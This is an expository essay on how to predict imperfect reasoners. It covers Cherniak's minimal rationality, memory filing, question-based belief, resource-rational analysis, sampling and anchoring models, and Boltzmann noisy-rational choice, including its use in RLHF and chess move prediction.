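People also miss easy inferences when they aren't thinking of the premises at the same time. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) borrows psychology's distinction between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds about six items, each for less than half a minute unless the person repeats it. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but beliefs stored there are nearly inactive. To use one as a premise or act on it, a person must first bring it into short-term memory.

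Suppose Jones proves that *a* = *b* at one stage of a long derivation and that *b* = *c* at another. Later he wonders whether *a* = *c* and can't work it out. He still believes both premises and would say so if asked, but he isn't thinking of both now. If someone showed him both together and he still claimed not to see that *a* = *c*, we would suspect that he was insincere or hadn't understood. Cherniak concludes that we hold people to a stricter standard for the beliefs they have in mind than for their other beliefs.

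Long-term memory is also organized by subject, so some beliefs rarely come to mind together. In Cherniak's example, Smith checks whether a petrol tank is empty by looking inside with a lighted match. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he isn't suicidal. Cherniak suggests that Smith has filed the first belief under ways of starting fires and the second under sources of light, and searched only the second file because he needed light. Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds left clear spots in their bacteria cultures and that no bacteria were growing in those spots. They seem to have filed the moulds under contamination, and didn't consider that a mould might be releasing something that stopped the bacteria.

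Irene Adler's lapse fits this account too. When the room filled with smoke, she was thinking about fire and the photograph, not about the warning she had heard about Holmes.

Cherniak finds it more plausible that Smith fails to recall, at the fatal moment, that his match has a flame than that he stops believing it. People forget and remember things all day, so if forgetting meant losing a belief, we would have to say that they keep losing their beliefs and getting them back. Cherniak also argues that some filing by subject is unavoidable, because searching all of a large memory would take too long.

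Like any account of error, the filing story can become empty, because whenever someone misses an obvious conclusion, we can say afterwards that the premises must have been in different files. To predict the lapse, we have to guess beforehand which premises are filed apart, for example from what the person is trying to do. An onlooker who saw Smith looking for a light could have worried about the match before he struck it.

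### A toy prediction

The ranking and the memory theory together let a predictor attach rough probabilities to an inference. Suppose the woman below the dam is staying in a rented cabin. To see that she is in danger, she has to combine the rain with what she knows about the dam, and she has to remember that the cabin is on the low side of the valley. We judge that she will take the first step with a probability of 0.95 and the second with a probability of 0.6. If the steps are independent, she reaches the conclusion with a probability of

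0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

So we expect her to realize the danger 57 per cent of the time. If we assumed ideal rationality, we would be certain that she realizes it, and the assent theory would give us no figure. We can also use the estimate to see how to help her. If a neighbour reminds her where the cabin is, the second step becomes certain and the figure rises to 95 per cent.

Steps may not be independent, since someone who is tired will probably do worse at both. In this example the dependence hardly matters, because the probability of making both steps has to lie between 0.55 and 0.60 however they are connected. It matters more in long chains. Ten independent steps at 0.95 each all succeed only about 60 per cent of the time, so even an agent who finds every step easy will often miss a distant conclusion.

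### The chess rule and the charge of vagueness

Dennett objected that any standard below perfection would be arbitrary, like a chess rule that allows *k* illegal moves, and asked what could guide our choice of standard. Cherniak replies that psychology can. To find out which inferences to expect of ten-year-old girls, we study how they reason and remember. Stich's "soft line" calls for this kind of research.

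The chess comparison applies to rules for good reasoning, not to forecasts. Cherniak distinguishes the two by setting a separate standard for what an agent ought to infer. It ought to make every inference that is sound, feasible for it and apparently useful, and no others. It would be foolish, for instance, to spend an afternoon deducing "*p* and *p*" and then "*p* and *p* and *p*". People often fall short of this standard too. A mathematician may have proved "if *p* then *q*" and then *p*, and need *q* for her next proof, without noticing that it follows from these results. She ought to have noticed, but we don't doubt that she believes them.

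The objection still has some force against Cherniak's further claim that an agent must satisfy his conditions to have beliefs at all, because that claim does require a pass mark. Experiments can show how many easy inferences a ten-year-old makes, but not how few she could make and still count as having beliefs. Cherniak accepts that the boundary is vague, and he leaves open whether there is any single inference, even the one about the dam, that every believer must be able to make. A predictor can leave this open too, because she only needs to know how often the agent will make the inference.

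Vagueness in a prediction can be an advantage. Cherniak points out that we can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair without knowing how much weight it will bear. By the time we had measured it, she would have sat down. Likewise, a vague prediction about someone's inferences, such as "she will probably see that", is often good enough to act on and takes much less evidence than a precise one.

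He concedes that his conditions allow only limited predictions by themselves. Adding psychology doesn't make the rationality assumption unnecessary. We can't predict that the woman will leave the cabin just from a ranking of inferences by difficulty, because we also need to know that her beliefs imply that the dam will break and that leaving would serve what she wants. We use logic and her goals to work out which conclusions are worth reaching, and then use psychology to estimate which of those she will reach.

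### Building up instead of revising downward

In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago (2006) argues that Dennett's method ascribes too many beliefs. Because a chess player knows the rules and can see the board, the method would ascribe to her the belief that the winning line wins and predict that she will play it. It would also predict very high marks for any first-year logic student who wants to answer the questions correctly. Jago proposes that we shouldn't ascribe a belief that the agent, given its limits, couldn't assent to.

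Dennett would start from perfect rationality and revise downward, but Jago finds no good method for doing this. We might discard the beliefs that take the most steps to justify. However, a mathematician who has worked on a theorem for months will hold beliefs in that area that are many steps from her starting point, while missing much simpler consequences elsewhere. We also may not be able to tell from a finished set of beliefs which steps led to it. If someone believes *p*, *q* and "if *p* then *q*", she may have inferred *q* from the other two, or started with *p* and *q* and inferred the conditional.

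Jago therefore has the predictor start with what the agent has observed and choose the rules of inference that it probably uses. Each step adds one new sentence, so the possible lines of reasoning branch. The predictor then finds the smallest number of steps, *δ*, needed to reach beliefs that would explain something the agent has done, and ascribes to the agent whatever beliefs it could reach in *δ* steps. To allow for people like the mathematician, the predictor can leave out lines of reasoning that go off topic.

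When a player's last move makes sense only if she reasoned four steps ahead, we should expect her to find other conclusions about the position that are four steps away. Cherniak's ranking doesn't give this prediction, because it only orders conclusions by how likely she is to reach them. *δ* estimates how far she will get, and we can test that estimate on her next move.

However, when an agent has time for only one inference step, Jago ascribes to it every conclusion it could draw in that step, even though it can draw only one of them. He also has to choose the inference rules to fit what people find hard. With a suitable set, inferring *q* from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* takes one step, while inferring "if not *q*, then not *p*" from "if *p* then *q*" takes seven. He says that this models the difference in difficulty without explaining it.

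### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek tries to explain which consequences of a belief are easy to infer. He complains that theories which treat beliefs as sentences have no principled way to pick out the easy ones. Anyone who believes that it is 8.30 pm also believes that it is evening, but no simple rule of logic leads from one sentence to the other. Saying that a rational agent believes every easy consequence of its beliefs may also lead back to deductive closure, because those consequences have easy consequences of their own, and the step can be repeated.

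He proposes that every belief is an answer to a question, and that a question is a way of dividing up the possibilities. "What is the date?" divides them more finely than "What month is it?", and anyone who has fully answered the first has answered the second, so the second question is part of the first. One belief is part of another if its question is part of the other's question and the other belief entails it. Minimally rational agents believe all the parts of their beliefs, so someone who thinks it is 13 March also thinks it is March. A part of a part is itself a part, so applying this rule again adds no new beliefs.

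Drawing other consequences takes work, because the agent has to ask a new question. Joe believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs, but he may never have asked how many eggs that makes. An eighteenth-century king could believe that England would avoid war with France without believing that it would avoid nuclear war, since he had no way of asking about nuclear war. Hoek distinguishes three obstacles: the agent may lack the concepts for a question, the question may be too big to keep in mind all at once, or the agent may not realize that it is the right question to ask.

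The puzzle about Kate illustrates the last of these. Hoek points out that the puzzle becomes easy once someone says "either Kate is married or she is unmarried". This sentence is true whatever the facts are, so it adds no information, but it makes people consider the two cases separately. On Cherniak's memory theory, a reminder helps by bringing back a belief the person already has. Hoek's theory predicts that a question can help even if it brings back no relevant fact. An experimenter could test this by giving half the participants the extra sentence and reminding the others of Jack's and George's marital status.

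The theories also disagree about contradictions. Hoek allows a minimally rational person to believe that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs have one person's height in common and don't conflict about it, so the contradiction appears only when all three are combined. But he doesn't allow that person to believe both that Jack and Jill are over twenty-one and that Jane and Jill are under eighteen, because these beliefs conflict about Jill's age. On Cherniak's theory, a person could keep both beliefs in separate files, as long as they never came to mind together. It would count against Hoek's theory if people regularly gave opposite answers to the same question in different settings without changing their minds in between.

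His boundary between easy and hard consequences is sharper than Cherniak's, but a predictor can use it only if she knows which questions the agent has asked. Someone who sees from her watch that it is 3.45 will know that it isn't yet four, but she may not realize that she has missed a 3.30 meeting unless she thinks to ask whether she has missed anything.

### Reacting to a detected error

In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Bergamaschi Ganapini focuses more on what makes a state a belief. If beliefs must respond to evidence, combine with other beliefs and guide action, then people have fewer beliefs than we normally suppose. Some philosophers therefore count anything a person sincerely asserts as a belief, however little it affects what she thinks or does. Bergamaschi Ganapini objects that we then can't distinguish believing something from imagining it or accepting it for the sake of argument.

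Cherniak's conditions on inference and action don't clearly draw this line either. A child pretending to be an elephant draws some conclusions from the pretence and acts on them. A lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent does the same, and keeps her case consistent. Bergamaschi Ganapini proposes that beliefs, even patchy, inert or badly supported ones, are distinguished by how people respond when they detect that a belief is irrational.

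This adds a prediction about what happens after someone discovers a mistake. Suppose a friend shows the lawyer over dinner that the evidence points to her client's guilt. If she has only accepted his innocence for the trial, she can agree with her friend and still defend her client the next morning. If she believes he is innocent, recognizing the conflict should disturb that belief in some way.

The people who judged suicide notes still held opinions of their own ability that matched their scores after the experimenters had shown them that the scores were made up. This looks like a counterexample, but they may have accepted that the scores were false without noticing that their opinions still depended on them. If so, they hadn't detected the fault, and we could test whether their opinions were beliefs in this sense by pointing it out and asking them again.

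## Rationality given the cost of thinking

Irene Adler missed Holmes's trick while her sitting room was full of smoke, but she worked it out by the next morning. Cherniak's conditions allow both, since she made some useful inferences each time, but they don't explain why she thought less during the alarm. One explanation is that thinking takes time. If she had stopped to ask whether the fire was real, she might have lost the photograph, but after the alarm she could think without hurrying.

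Minimal rationality sets only a minimum standard for an agent's reasoning. A theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking sets an optimum, which is to think until further thought is no longer worth the time and effort. Predictions based on this optimum are more definite and easier to refute.

### Satisficing, bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. The room must cost less than $150, be within five miles, have at least three stars and come with a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. She may pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and book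 a barely satisfactory one for nearly $150. It would then be wrong to predict that she books the best room, but an observer who knew her conditions and the order of the listings could predict her choice.

Simon's idea doesn't specify the minimum she should accept, but for simple problems we can calculate it. Suppose that each new room is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to her, and that looking at one more costs her $2 worth of time. If she has already found a room worth $80, the next has a 20 per cent chance of being better, and a better one would be worth $10 more on average. Looking again therefore gains her an average of 0.2 × $10 = $2, which equals the cost, so she should take the first room worth at least $80. If each look costs $8, the minimum falls to $60.

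Calculations like this tune one number in a method already chosen. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask more broadly which of all the programs a given machine can run would do best in the machine's environment. They call a machine with that program bounded-optimal. They contrast it with a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. A bounded-optimal program may play worse moves, but no other program would do better overall on the same machine. An agent can always meet this standard in principle, unlike ideal rationality, because only programs that the machine can run are compared.

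Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to people. Let *H* be the set of methods of thinking that a person's brain can carry out. The resource-rational method *h*\* is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting its expected cost:

*h*\* = argmax over *h* in *H* of ( E[*u*(result of *h*)] − E[cost of *h*] ).

Here *u* is how good the resulting judgement or decision is for the person. The cost is what she could have gained by spending the same time and mental effort on something else. A researcher starts with the problem people have to solve, makes assumptions about which mental operations they have and what each costs, and works out the best method. She then compares the method's results with what people do, and revises her assumptions if the two don't match.

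Satisficing is therefore one method among many, and it can be the best. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable bar is bounded-optimal for certain problems where gathering information uses up resources. A predictor who follows Dennett's policy of revising downward can also use their approach to identify and remove the inferences that would take more of the agent's resources than they are worth.

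### One sample or five

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) consider someone deciding whether to drive to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. She can't calculate the exact chance of traffic on each route, but she can imagine how the traffic might be today and see which route would be faster. Each imagined case is a sample, and she can take several and choose the route that is faster in most of them.

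Suppose that each sample has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the better route. With three samples, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Now suppose picking the better route earns a reward of 1 and each sample subtracts 0.05 from the total. The table also shows the results when the reward is 2.

| Samples | Chance of picking the better route | Net value, prize of 1 | Net value, prize of 2 |
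|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.650 | 1.350 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.634 | 1.418 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.587 | 1.424 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.524 | 1.398 |

With a prize of 1, she should take one sample before choosing a route. She will pick the worse route three times in ten, and any method that made her more accurate would leave her worse off. With a prize of 2, she should take five samples. A predictor who knows the cost of a sample can therefore forecast how often she will go wrong and how much she will improve when more is at stake, which Cherniak's conditions don't allow.

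Vul and colleagues consider how much time thinking takes. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each choice takes a second, and each correct choice pays $1 with no penalty for errors. She can make 100 random guesses and expect $50. If she spends an extra second thinking before each choice, she can make only 50 choices and earn at most $50. Thinking, which they model as taking samples, becomes more worthwhile as acting gets slower relative to sampling. When an error costs as much as a correct choice earns, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as taking a sample.

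Their agent also gains less from extra samples than the woman in the table does, because it earns money only if the route it picks is faster that day. If the better route is faster on 70 per cent of days, even an agent with unlimited time to think picks the faster route only 70 per cent of the time. With one sample, the agent picks it 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time, and with five samples about 63 per cent.

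Sampling would explain a well-known oddity called probability matching. When one of two options pays off 70 per cent of the time, people tend to choose it about 70 per cent of the time, although they would win more by always choosing it. Someone who takes one sample before each choice will do the same. As the theory predicts, people in studies reported by Lieder and Griffiths gradually moved from matching towards always choosing the better option when more money was at stake.

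It would also explain why groups often look more rational than their members. In an experiment that Vul and colleagues describe, people predicted a cake's total baking time from how long it had already been in the oven. The median answer was close to that of an ideal reasoner who knew the real distribution of baking times. Individual answers were spread out much as the possible baking times were, as if each person had thought of one or a few cakes. A predictor could forecast the spread of answers quite well without being able to forecast any one person's answer.

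### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

Errors from sampling are scattered, but the time that thinking takes can also produce a systematic bias. In anchoring, people's estimates of a number stay too close to their first guess. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model in which a person starts from an initial idea, considers changes to it one at a time, and accepts or rejects each with some probability. If she continued long enough, she would reach the best answer her information allows. But considering each change takes time, so she stops early, while her estimate is still too close to her first guess.

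A simplified version without the randomness shows why the estimate errs toward its starting point. Suppose a visitor estimates how many seats a theatre has by starting from the 400 in her local theatre, and everything she knows, taken together, supports an estimate of 800. Each adjustment halves the remaining distance, and is worth the effort only if it reduces her error by more than 40 seats. The first three adjustments reduce it by 200, 100 and 50, so she makes them. The fourth would reduce it by only 25, so she stops at 750. If she had started from 1,200 seats, she would have stopped at 850.

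Her estimate always errs toward her starting point. The model also predicts how the error will change. If her time becomes twice as valuable, she will stop after two adjustments, at 700. If errors matter twice as much, she will make four adjustments and reach 775. Someone who knew only that people anchor could predict the direction of the error but not these changes.

According to Lieder and Griffiths, many anchoring results are consistent with people stopping their thinking at the best point, given what their time is worth, though psychologists have usually taken anchoring to show that people think too little. Sometimes people seem to stop too late. In experiments where they earn points by judging whether more dots are moving left or right, they spend longer gathering evidence than they should to earn the most points per second. So even where it is clear what people lose by taking longer,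 the optimum doesn't always predict what they do.

### Predicting which payoffs people will look at

A stronger test is whether the theory can predict a method that nobody had thought of. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people choose between several bets whose payoffs depend on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Participants know how likely each colour is but must click on a payoff to see it, so the researchers can see what they consider and when they stop.

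A computer program searched for the method of choosing between bets that best balanced winnings against effort. For problems with low stakes and one colour much more likely than the others, it found a method the researchers had not seen before. The method looks only at what each bet pays for the likely colour and takes the first that pays enough. In the researchers' illustration, the search through the bets ends at a payoff of $0.22. A follow-up experiment found that people use this method specifically in the kind of problem where it is best.

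In related work on planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, but only about 55 per cent of their mental steps matched the optimal strategy. The theory was better at predicting how well people would do than what they would think about next. This makes sense if many slightly different methods work almost equally well, since neither evolution nor practice would then favour one over another.

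In *Foundations of Rationality*, Chater (2025) describes rational computation with limited resources as a current focus of cognitive science, and thinks sampling may explain some systematic errors about probability. He also notes that rational models tend to work best for vision and movement control, which are fast and need no deliberation. A predictor therefore shouldn't assume that people reason badly whenever they respond quickly.

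### Choosing how to think also takes thought

If thinking takes effort, so does working out how much to think. Thorstad illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick a figure at once, or first choose a method for working it out. But choosing a method takes effort too, so perhaps she should first choose a method for choosing methods, and so on. Each new problem includes effort that the previous one left out. Russell and Subramanian add that deciding which calculations to make is often harder than solving the original problem.

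Some theorists reply by proving that under certain conditions the series of problems settles to a limit, or that beyond some level further reflection always leads to the same act. Thorstad doubts that these proofs help, because people with limited minds don't seem to face infinite series of decisions about how to decide.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by moving the optimization out of the agent. A designer looks for the best program, and the machine just runs it. Lieder and Griffiths say much the same about people, with evolution, learning and other people's example in place of the designer. The woman looking for a hotel uses a rule that has worked well for her before, rather than calculating how good a hotel must be for her to accept it.

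This stops the regress, but it also limits what the theory can predict. Good rules take time to develop, so we should expect near-optimal searching from someone who books hotels every week but not from someone booking one for the first time. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and say that people's methods can only be as good as what they and their ancestors have learned about their surroundings allows. The predictor also has to find the best method herself, and may have less time to do so than evolution had.

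### Costs chosen after the fact

A theorist who is free to choose the cost of thinking can make almost any error count as rational. In the sampling example, one sample is best if each costs between about 0.042 and 0.2, three are best between about 0.026 and 0.042, and five between about 0.019 and 0.026. Some cost makes any odd number of samples optimal. The rationality assumption then faces the same charge of emptiness as when a theorist invents desires to fit behavior.

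Lieder and Griffiths call the freedom to revise assumptions about mental limits "a double-edged sword". But they argue that these limits are real properties of the brain, which researchers can measure separately with tests of memory or processing speed. Where nobody has measured a limit, they want researchers to judge a model by how well it predicts results it wasn't built to fit.

The sampling example shows how much measuring the cost of a sample narrows the theory's predictions. Suppose we have seen the woman take one sample for a prize of 1. We can conclude only that a sample costs her between 0.042 and 0.2, and if the prize doubles, the theory allows one, three or five samples. If we had timed her beforehand and knew that a sample costs 0.05, the theory would predict five for the doubled prize, and we would have to give it up or change it if she took one.

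Researchers often still estimate the effort of thinking from the behaviour they want to explain. Ma and Woodford, commenting on the article, complained that there was no principled way to decide which limits to assume, and that published models differ widely. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that this needed work. Until researchers can measure more of the effort of thinking, a good fit between one of these models and people's errors is weak evidence that avoiding the errors isn't worth it.

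### Errors that survive when thinking is cheap

Some mistakes would take almost no effort to avoid. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many highly intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. One addition would show them their mistake, since if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Thorstad cites evidence that people who give the wrong answer are aware that they may be making a mistake, so the effort of noticing the risk can't be what stops them from checking.

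A defender can say that checking isn't worth even a few seconds if nothing depends on the answer. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar point about people's shallow beliefs on subjects like astronomy, which seldom affect decisions that matter to them. If this is right, people should make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose. As we saw, paying people for correct answers does reduce the conjunction fallacy, though it doesn't eliminate it. The defense works less well for the subjects with the half-covered cards who defended their choice even after seeing the answer, because it is hard to see what effort they were saving.

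More serious lapses seem harder to excuse. Cherniak's Smith, who looked into a petrol tank with a lighted match, could have saved his life with a second's thought. Lieder and Griffiths would answer that we have to judge a method of thinking by its average results over all the situations a person meets. Someone who checked everything he knew about matches before striking one would waste a lot of time, and even the best method people have the time and ability to use will sometimes be too hasty and sometimes too slow. This is a fair reply about one accident, but it means that single cases can't count against the theory, so a critic has to show that people think too little in a whole class of situations.

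Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that our minds may suit the surroundings in which they evolved better than those we live in now. Human memory works well for finding the way and for social life, for example, but badly for ten-digit numbers. In a commentary printed with the article, the psychologists Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell object that if a theorist can always blame an error on a method that evolved for something else, the theory can explain almost anything. As with costs, the remedy is to specify the earlier surroundings before looking at the errors.

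Lieder and Griffiths say they use the optimum to find good models, not to prove that people are rational. They say its successes show only that it is useful. A predictor can likewise use it as a first guess about how someone will think, and correct that guess when the person does something else.

### What a predictor has to know

To apply the idea to a particular agent, a predictor needs to know which methods the agent can carry out, how long they take, how bad a mistake would be for it, and what else it could do with the time. She also needs some idea of the situations in which the agent learned its methods.

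Psychologists have measured some of the limits on human thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds seven items, give or take two, and later estimates as low as four. People can follow about five moving objects among ten identical ones. They often take twice as long to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour.

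These measurements matter only in combination with the agent's situation. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model that predicts how many items a person will choose to memorize from how much her memory can hold, how bad it would be to misremember, and how long it takes to look something up again. If she is copying figures between two pages that are side by side, she will probably carry over a few at a time and look back often. If the first page is in another room, she will try to remember more at once. A predictor who knew only how much her memory could hold would miss this difference, because her memory is the same in both cases.

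## Noisy rationality: better options chosen more often

A predictor rarely knows which methods of thinking an agent could use or how much time and effort each one takes. She can often do without this information by using a noisy-rational model, which assumes only that the agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. A single number in the model represents every cause of error, from haste to a slip of the finger.

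In the usual version of the model, the probability that the agent does act *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β × U(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × U(*x*)),

where U(*a*) is the utility of the act, exp(*z*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *z*, and the sum runs over all the acts *x* that the agent could do. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choice follows value. Researchers also call the model Boltzmann-rational, because the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used the same formula to describe how molecules in a gas share out energy.

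For three acts with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| β | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer and closer to always taking the best act.

### Where the formula comes from

One source is the mathematical psychology of R. Duncan Luce. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes Luce's rule, in which each option has a positive number for its desirability and people choose it with probability proportional to that number. The formula above follows if desirability is an exponential function of utility. An exponential is a natural choice if only differences in utility matter, because adding the same amount to every utility then leaves the probabilities unchanged.

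Economists reached the same formula through random utility theory. Suppose the agent always takes the option it values most, but its value for each option has a random part that the observer can't see. If these random parts are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those in the formula. On this reading, the agent may be making no mistakes, and its choices look noisy because the observer can't see everything that determines them.

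We can also derive the formula without any theory of how people choose. Suppose we know only the average utility Ū that an agent gets over many choices. Many rules of choice would produce that average, and most of them include some further pattern that we have no evidence for. To avoid this, we look for the most random rule, using entropy as the measure of randomness:

H = −Σ P(*x*) ln P(*x*).

Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if every act is equally likely. We want the largest H for which the probabilities add up to 1 and the average utility is Ū. Lagrange's method handles the two conditions by adding each of them, multiplied by an unknown constant, to the quantity we are maximizing:

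H + β(Σ P(*x*)U(*x*) − Ū) + λ(Σ P(*x*) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero, so

−ln P(*x*) − 1 + βU(*x*) + λ = 0.

Solving this gives P(*x*) = exp(λ − 1) × exp(βU(*x*)). The first factor is the same for every act and makes the probabilities add up to 1, so this is the noisy-rational formula. β takes whatever value produces the right average utility. For example, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, an agent that averages 1.575 has a β of 1.

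The same probabilities are also the best an agent can do if being selective lowers its utility. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to do any of *n* acts and loses 1/β in utility for each unit of information it uses to narrow down its choice. Its total loss is then (ln *n* − H)/β. With our three acts and β = 1, always taking the best act gives a utility of 2 but loses 1.10, which leaves 0.90. Choosing at random gives 1 and loses nothing. The noisy-rational agent averages 1.575 and loses 0.266, which leaves 1.309, the most that any choice probabilities can achieve. This makes the model a simple case of resource-rational analysis in which information is the only resource counted.

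### Errors that are allowed but limited

The model gives every act some probability, so people's occasional irrational acts don't refute it. If the boy at the lemonade stand gives the wrong change once, a predictor who uses the model has nothing to retract.

Noisy rationality still limits how often errors can happen, and it limits serious errors most. When there are two options, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × the difference in utility). If β is 1, the agent takes an option that is 1 unit of utility worse about 27 per cent of the time, but takes one that is 5 units worse only about once in 150 choices. If we saw it make the larger mistake ten times in a hundred choices, we would have to conclude that we were wrong about β or about what the agent wants.

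This works only if the predictor fixes both β and the utilities beforehand. The formula contains only their product, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, and a β of 1 has no meaning until we choose a unit for utility, such as dollars. Someone who lowers β after each surprise can fit almost any record of behaviour, just as Dennett could fit the lectern's behaviour by choosing suitable desires for it.

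One surprising choice can't refute a model that predicts probabilities, so researchers score the model over many choices. For each choice, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the agent did, and reverse its sign. They then average the results, and a lower score is better. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69, while a model that gave only a 1 per cent chance to what the agent did scores 4.6 for that choice.

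### Working out where someone is going

The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people make a similar assumption when they watch someone act. In experiments published in 2009, participants watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged which of several marked goals it was heading for. The researchers calculated what an observer should conclude if the figure usually, but not always, moves closer to its goal. Participants' judgements closely matched these calculations, particularly when the calculations also allowed the figure to change its goal on the way.

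A small example shows why the observer has to allow for noise. Suppose a step to the left brings the figure one step closer to goal A and one step further from goal B, and a step to the right does the reverse. If each remaining step costs 1 and β is 1, the figure will go left with probability 0.88 if it wants A and 0.12 if it wants B. An observer who initially thought the goals equally likely should be 88 per cent sure of A after one step to the left and 98 per cent sure after two. If the second step is to the right instead, she should return to even odds. An observer who assumed perfect planning and a fixed goal would be certain of A after the first step to the left, and could not explain a second step to the right, because neither goal allows both steps.

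The experiments are evidence about how people interpret others. They don't tell us whether people's own mistakes follow the formula.

### Errors that lean one way

As long as β is positive, the model gives the better of two options a probability above one half. It therefore can't describe someone who usually picks the worse one, which is what a systematic bias often leads people to do.

With more than two options, the model still implies that no wrong answer is more popular than the right one. In Wason's selection task, people choose the vowel and the even number together more than ten times as often as the right pair, so no positive β fits if people want to get the answer right. A negative β doesn't fit either, because it would make the right pair the least popular of the 16 possible selections. The two common mistakes and the right answer leave only about 16 per cent of people to share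 the other 13 selections, so some of those must be rarer than the right pair.

A predictor can keep the formula by changing its inputs. She can suppose that people want the right answer but wrongly believe that the even number will help, and then apply the noise to what they believe. This gives a good prediction, but she has to learn about the false belief from psychology because the formula doesn't supply it.

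A different repair is to let β vary. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, are concerned with training AI language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They point out that a fixed β treats people's errors as uniform noise. In their method, a second language model estimates the probability *D* that a bias such as the conjunction fallacy lay behind a particular choice, and then

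β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*))),

so that β falls from near 1 to near 0 as *D* rises past a threshold θ, and *k* sets how abruptly it falls. They report that models trained in this way favoured biased answers less, even when three quarters of the training choices were biased. The researchers built that proportion into the data themselves, so it says nothing about how often people are biased.

Discounting a suspect judgement helps someone who wants to learn what people really prefer, but it helps a forecaster much less. Even if she lowers β to zero, she will expect the biased answer only half the time, though most people may choose it.

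### How many options are there?

Suppose someone is equally likely to travel by car or by train, and her household then buys a second car identical to the first. The model now assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three equally good options, so it predicts that she will drive two thirds of the time, even though the second car gives her no new reason to drive.

According to random utility theory, the formula fails here because it assumes that the random part of each option's value is independent of the others. If she doesn't feel like driving today, both cars are less appealing to her.

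Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates are common, and the predictor's description of the situation can create them. In the earlier example, fetching the photograph is worth 95 to Irene Adler and leaving it is worth 70. If β is 0.1, she fetches it with a probability of 0.92. If we divide "leaving it" into staying seated, going to the window and calling a servant, each worth 70, the probability drops to 0.80, although nothing about Adler has changed.

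Bobu and colleagues met the problem in robotics, where a robot has to predict which path a person will take and there are infinitely many paths, most of them very like some others. Their solution is to divide each option's weight by the number of options like it. For separate options, we can write this as

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × U(*a*)) / Σ *s*(*a*, *x*),

where *s*(*a*, *x*) measures how similar two options are, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Each of the two cars then has its weight halved, and the traveller drives half the time, as before.

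They tested this by asking people online to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had one good path round the obstacle on each side, and 47.5 per cent of them went left. The other group had the same path on the left but three similar ones on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. From the first group's choices, the standard formula predicts 23 per cent for the second group, and the corrected formula predicts 47.5 per cent.

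The standard formula clearly fails here, but the second group had only 37 people. About 15 of them went left, where the correction predicts 17 or 18, and the experiment is too small to show whether that remaining gap is real. Neither formula predicted that people would slightly prefer one of the three paths on the right. A predictor who uses the correction must also decide how alike two options must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues set this automatically from the spread of the available paths, but it is still a judgement about how people see their options, which can't be derived from utilities alone.

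### Chess moves

Chess is a severe test of prediction because websites store hundreds of millions of human games and strong engines can evaluate each move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, which introduced Maia, first measured how well ordinary engines predict the moves of players rated from 1100 to 1900 on Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525.

The chess engine Stockfish, which searches for the best move, picked the move the human played between 33 and 41 per cent of the time. This is far better than chance, so assuming that players choose the best move helps predict what they will do. The researchers also limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could look, a simple way to model limited computation. The version that searched deepest still predicted human moves best, even those of quite weak players. Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, matched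 at most 46 per cent of human moves.

Adding noise to an engine's evaluations couldn't improve these figures. For any positive β, the move with the highest evaluation is still the most probable, so a noisy-rational model built on Stockfish would predict the same move as Stockfish. Using a lower β for weaker players would make the prediction less confident without changing the predicted move.

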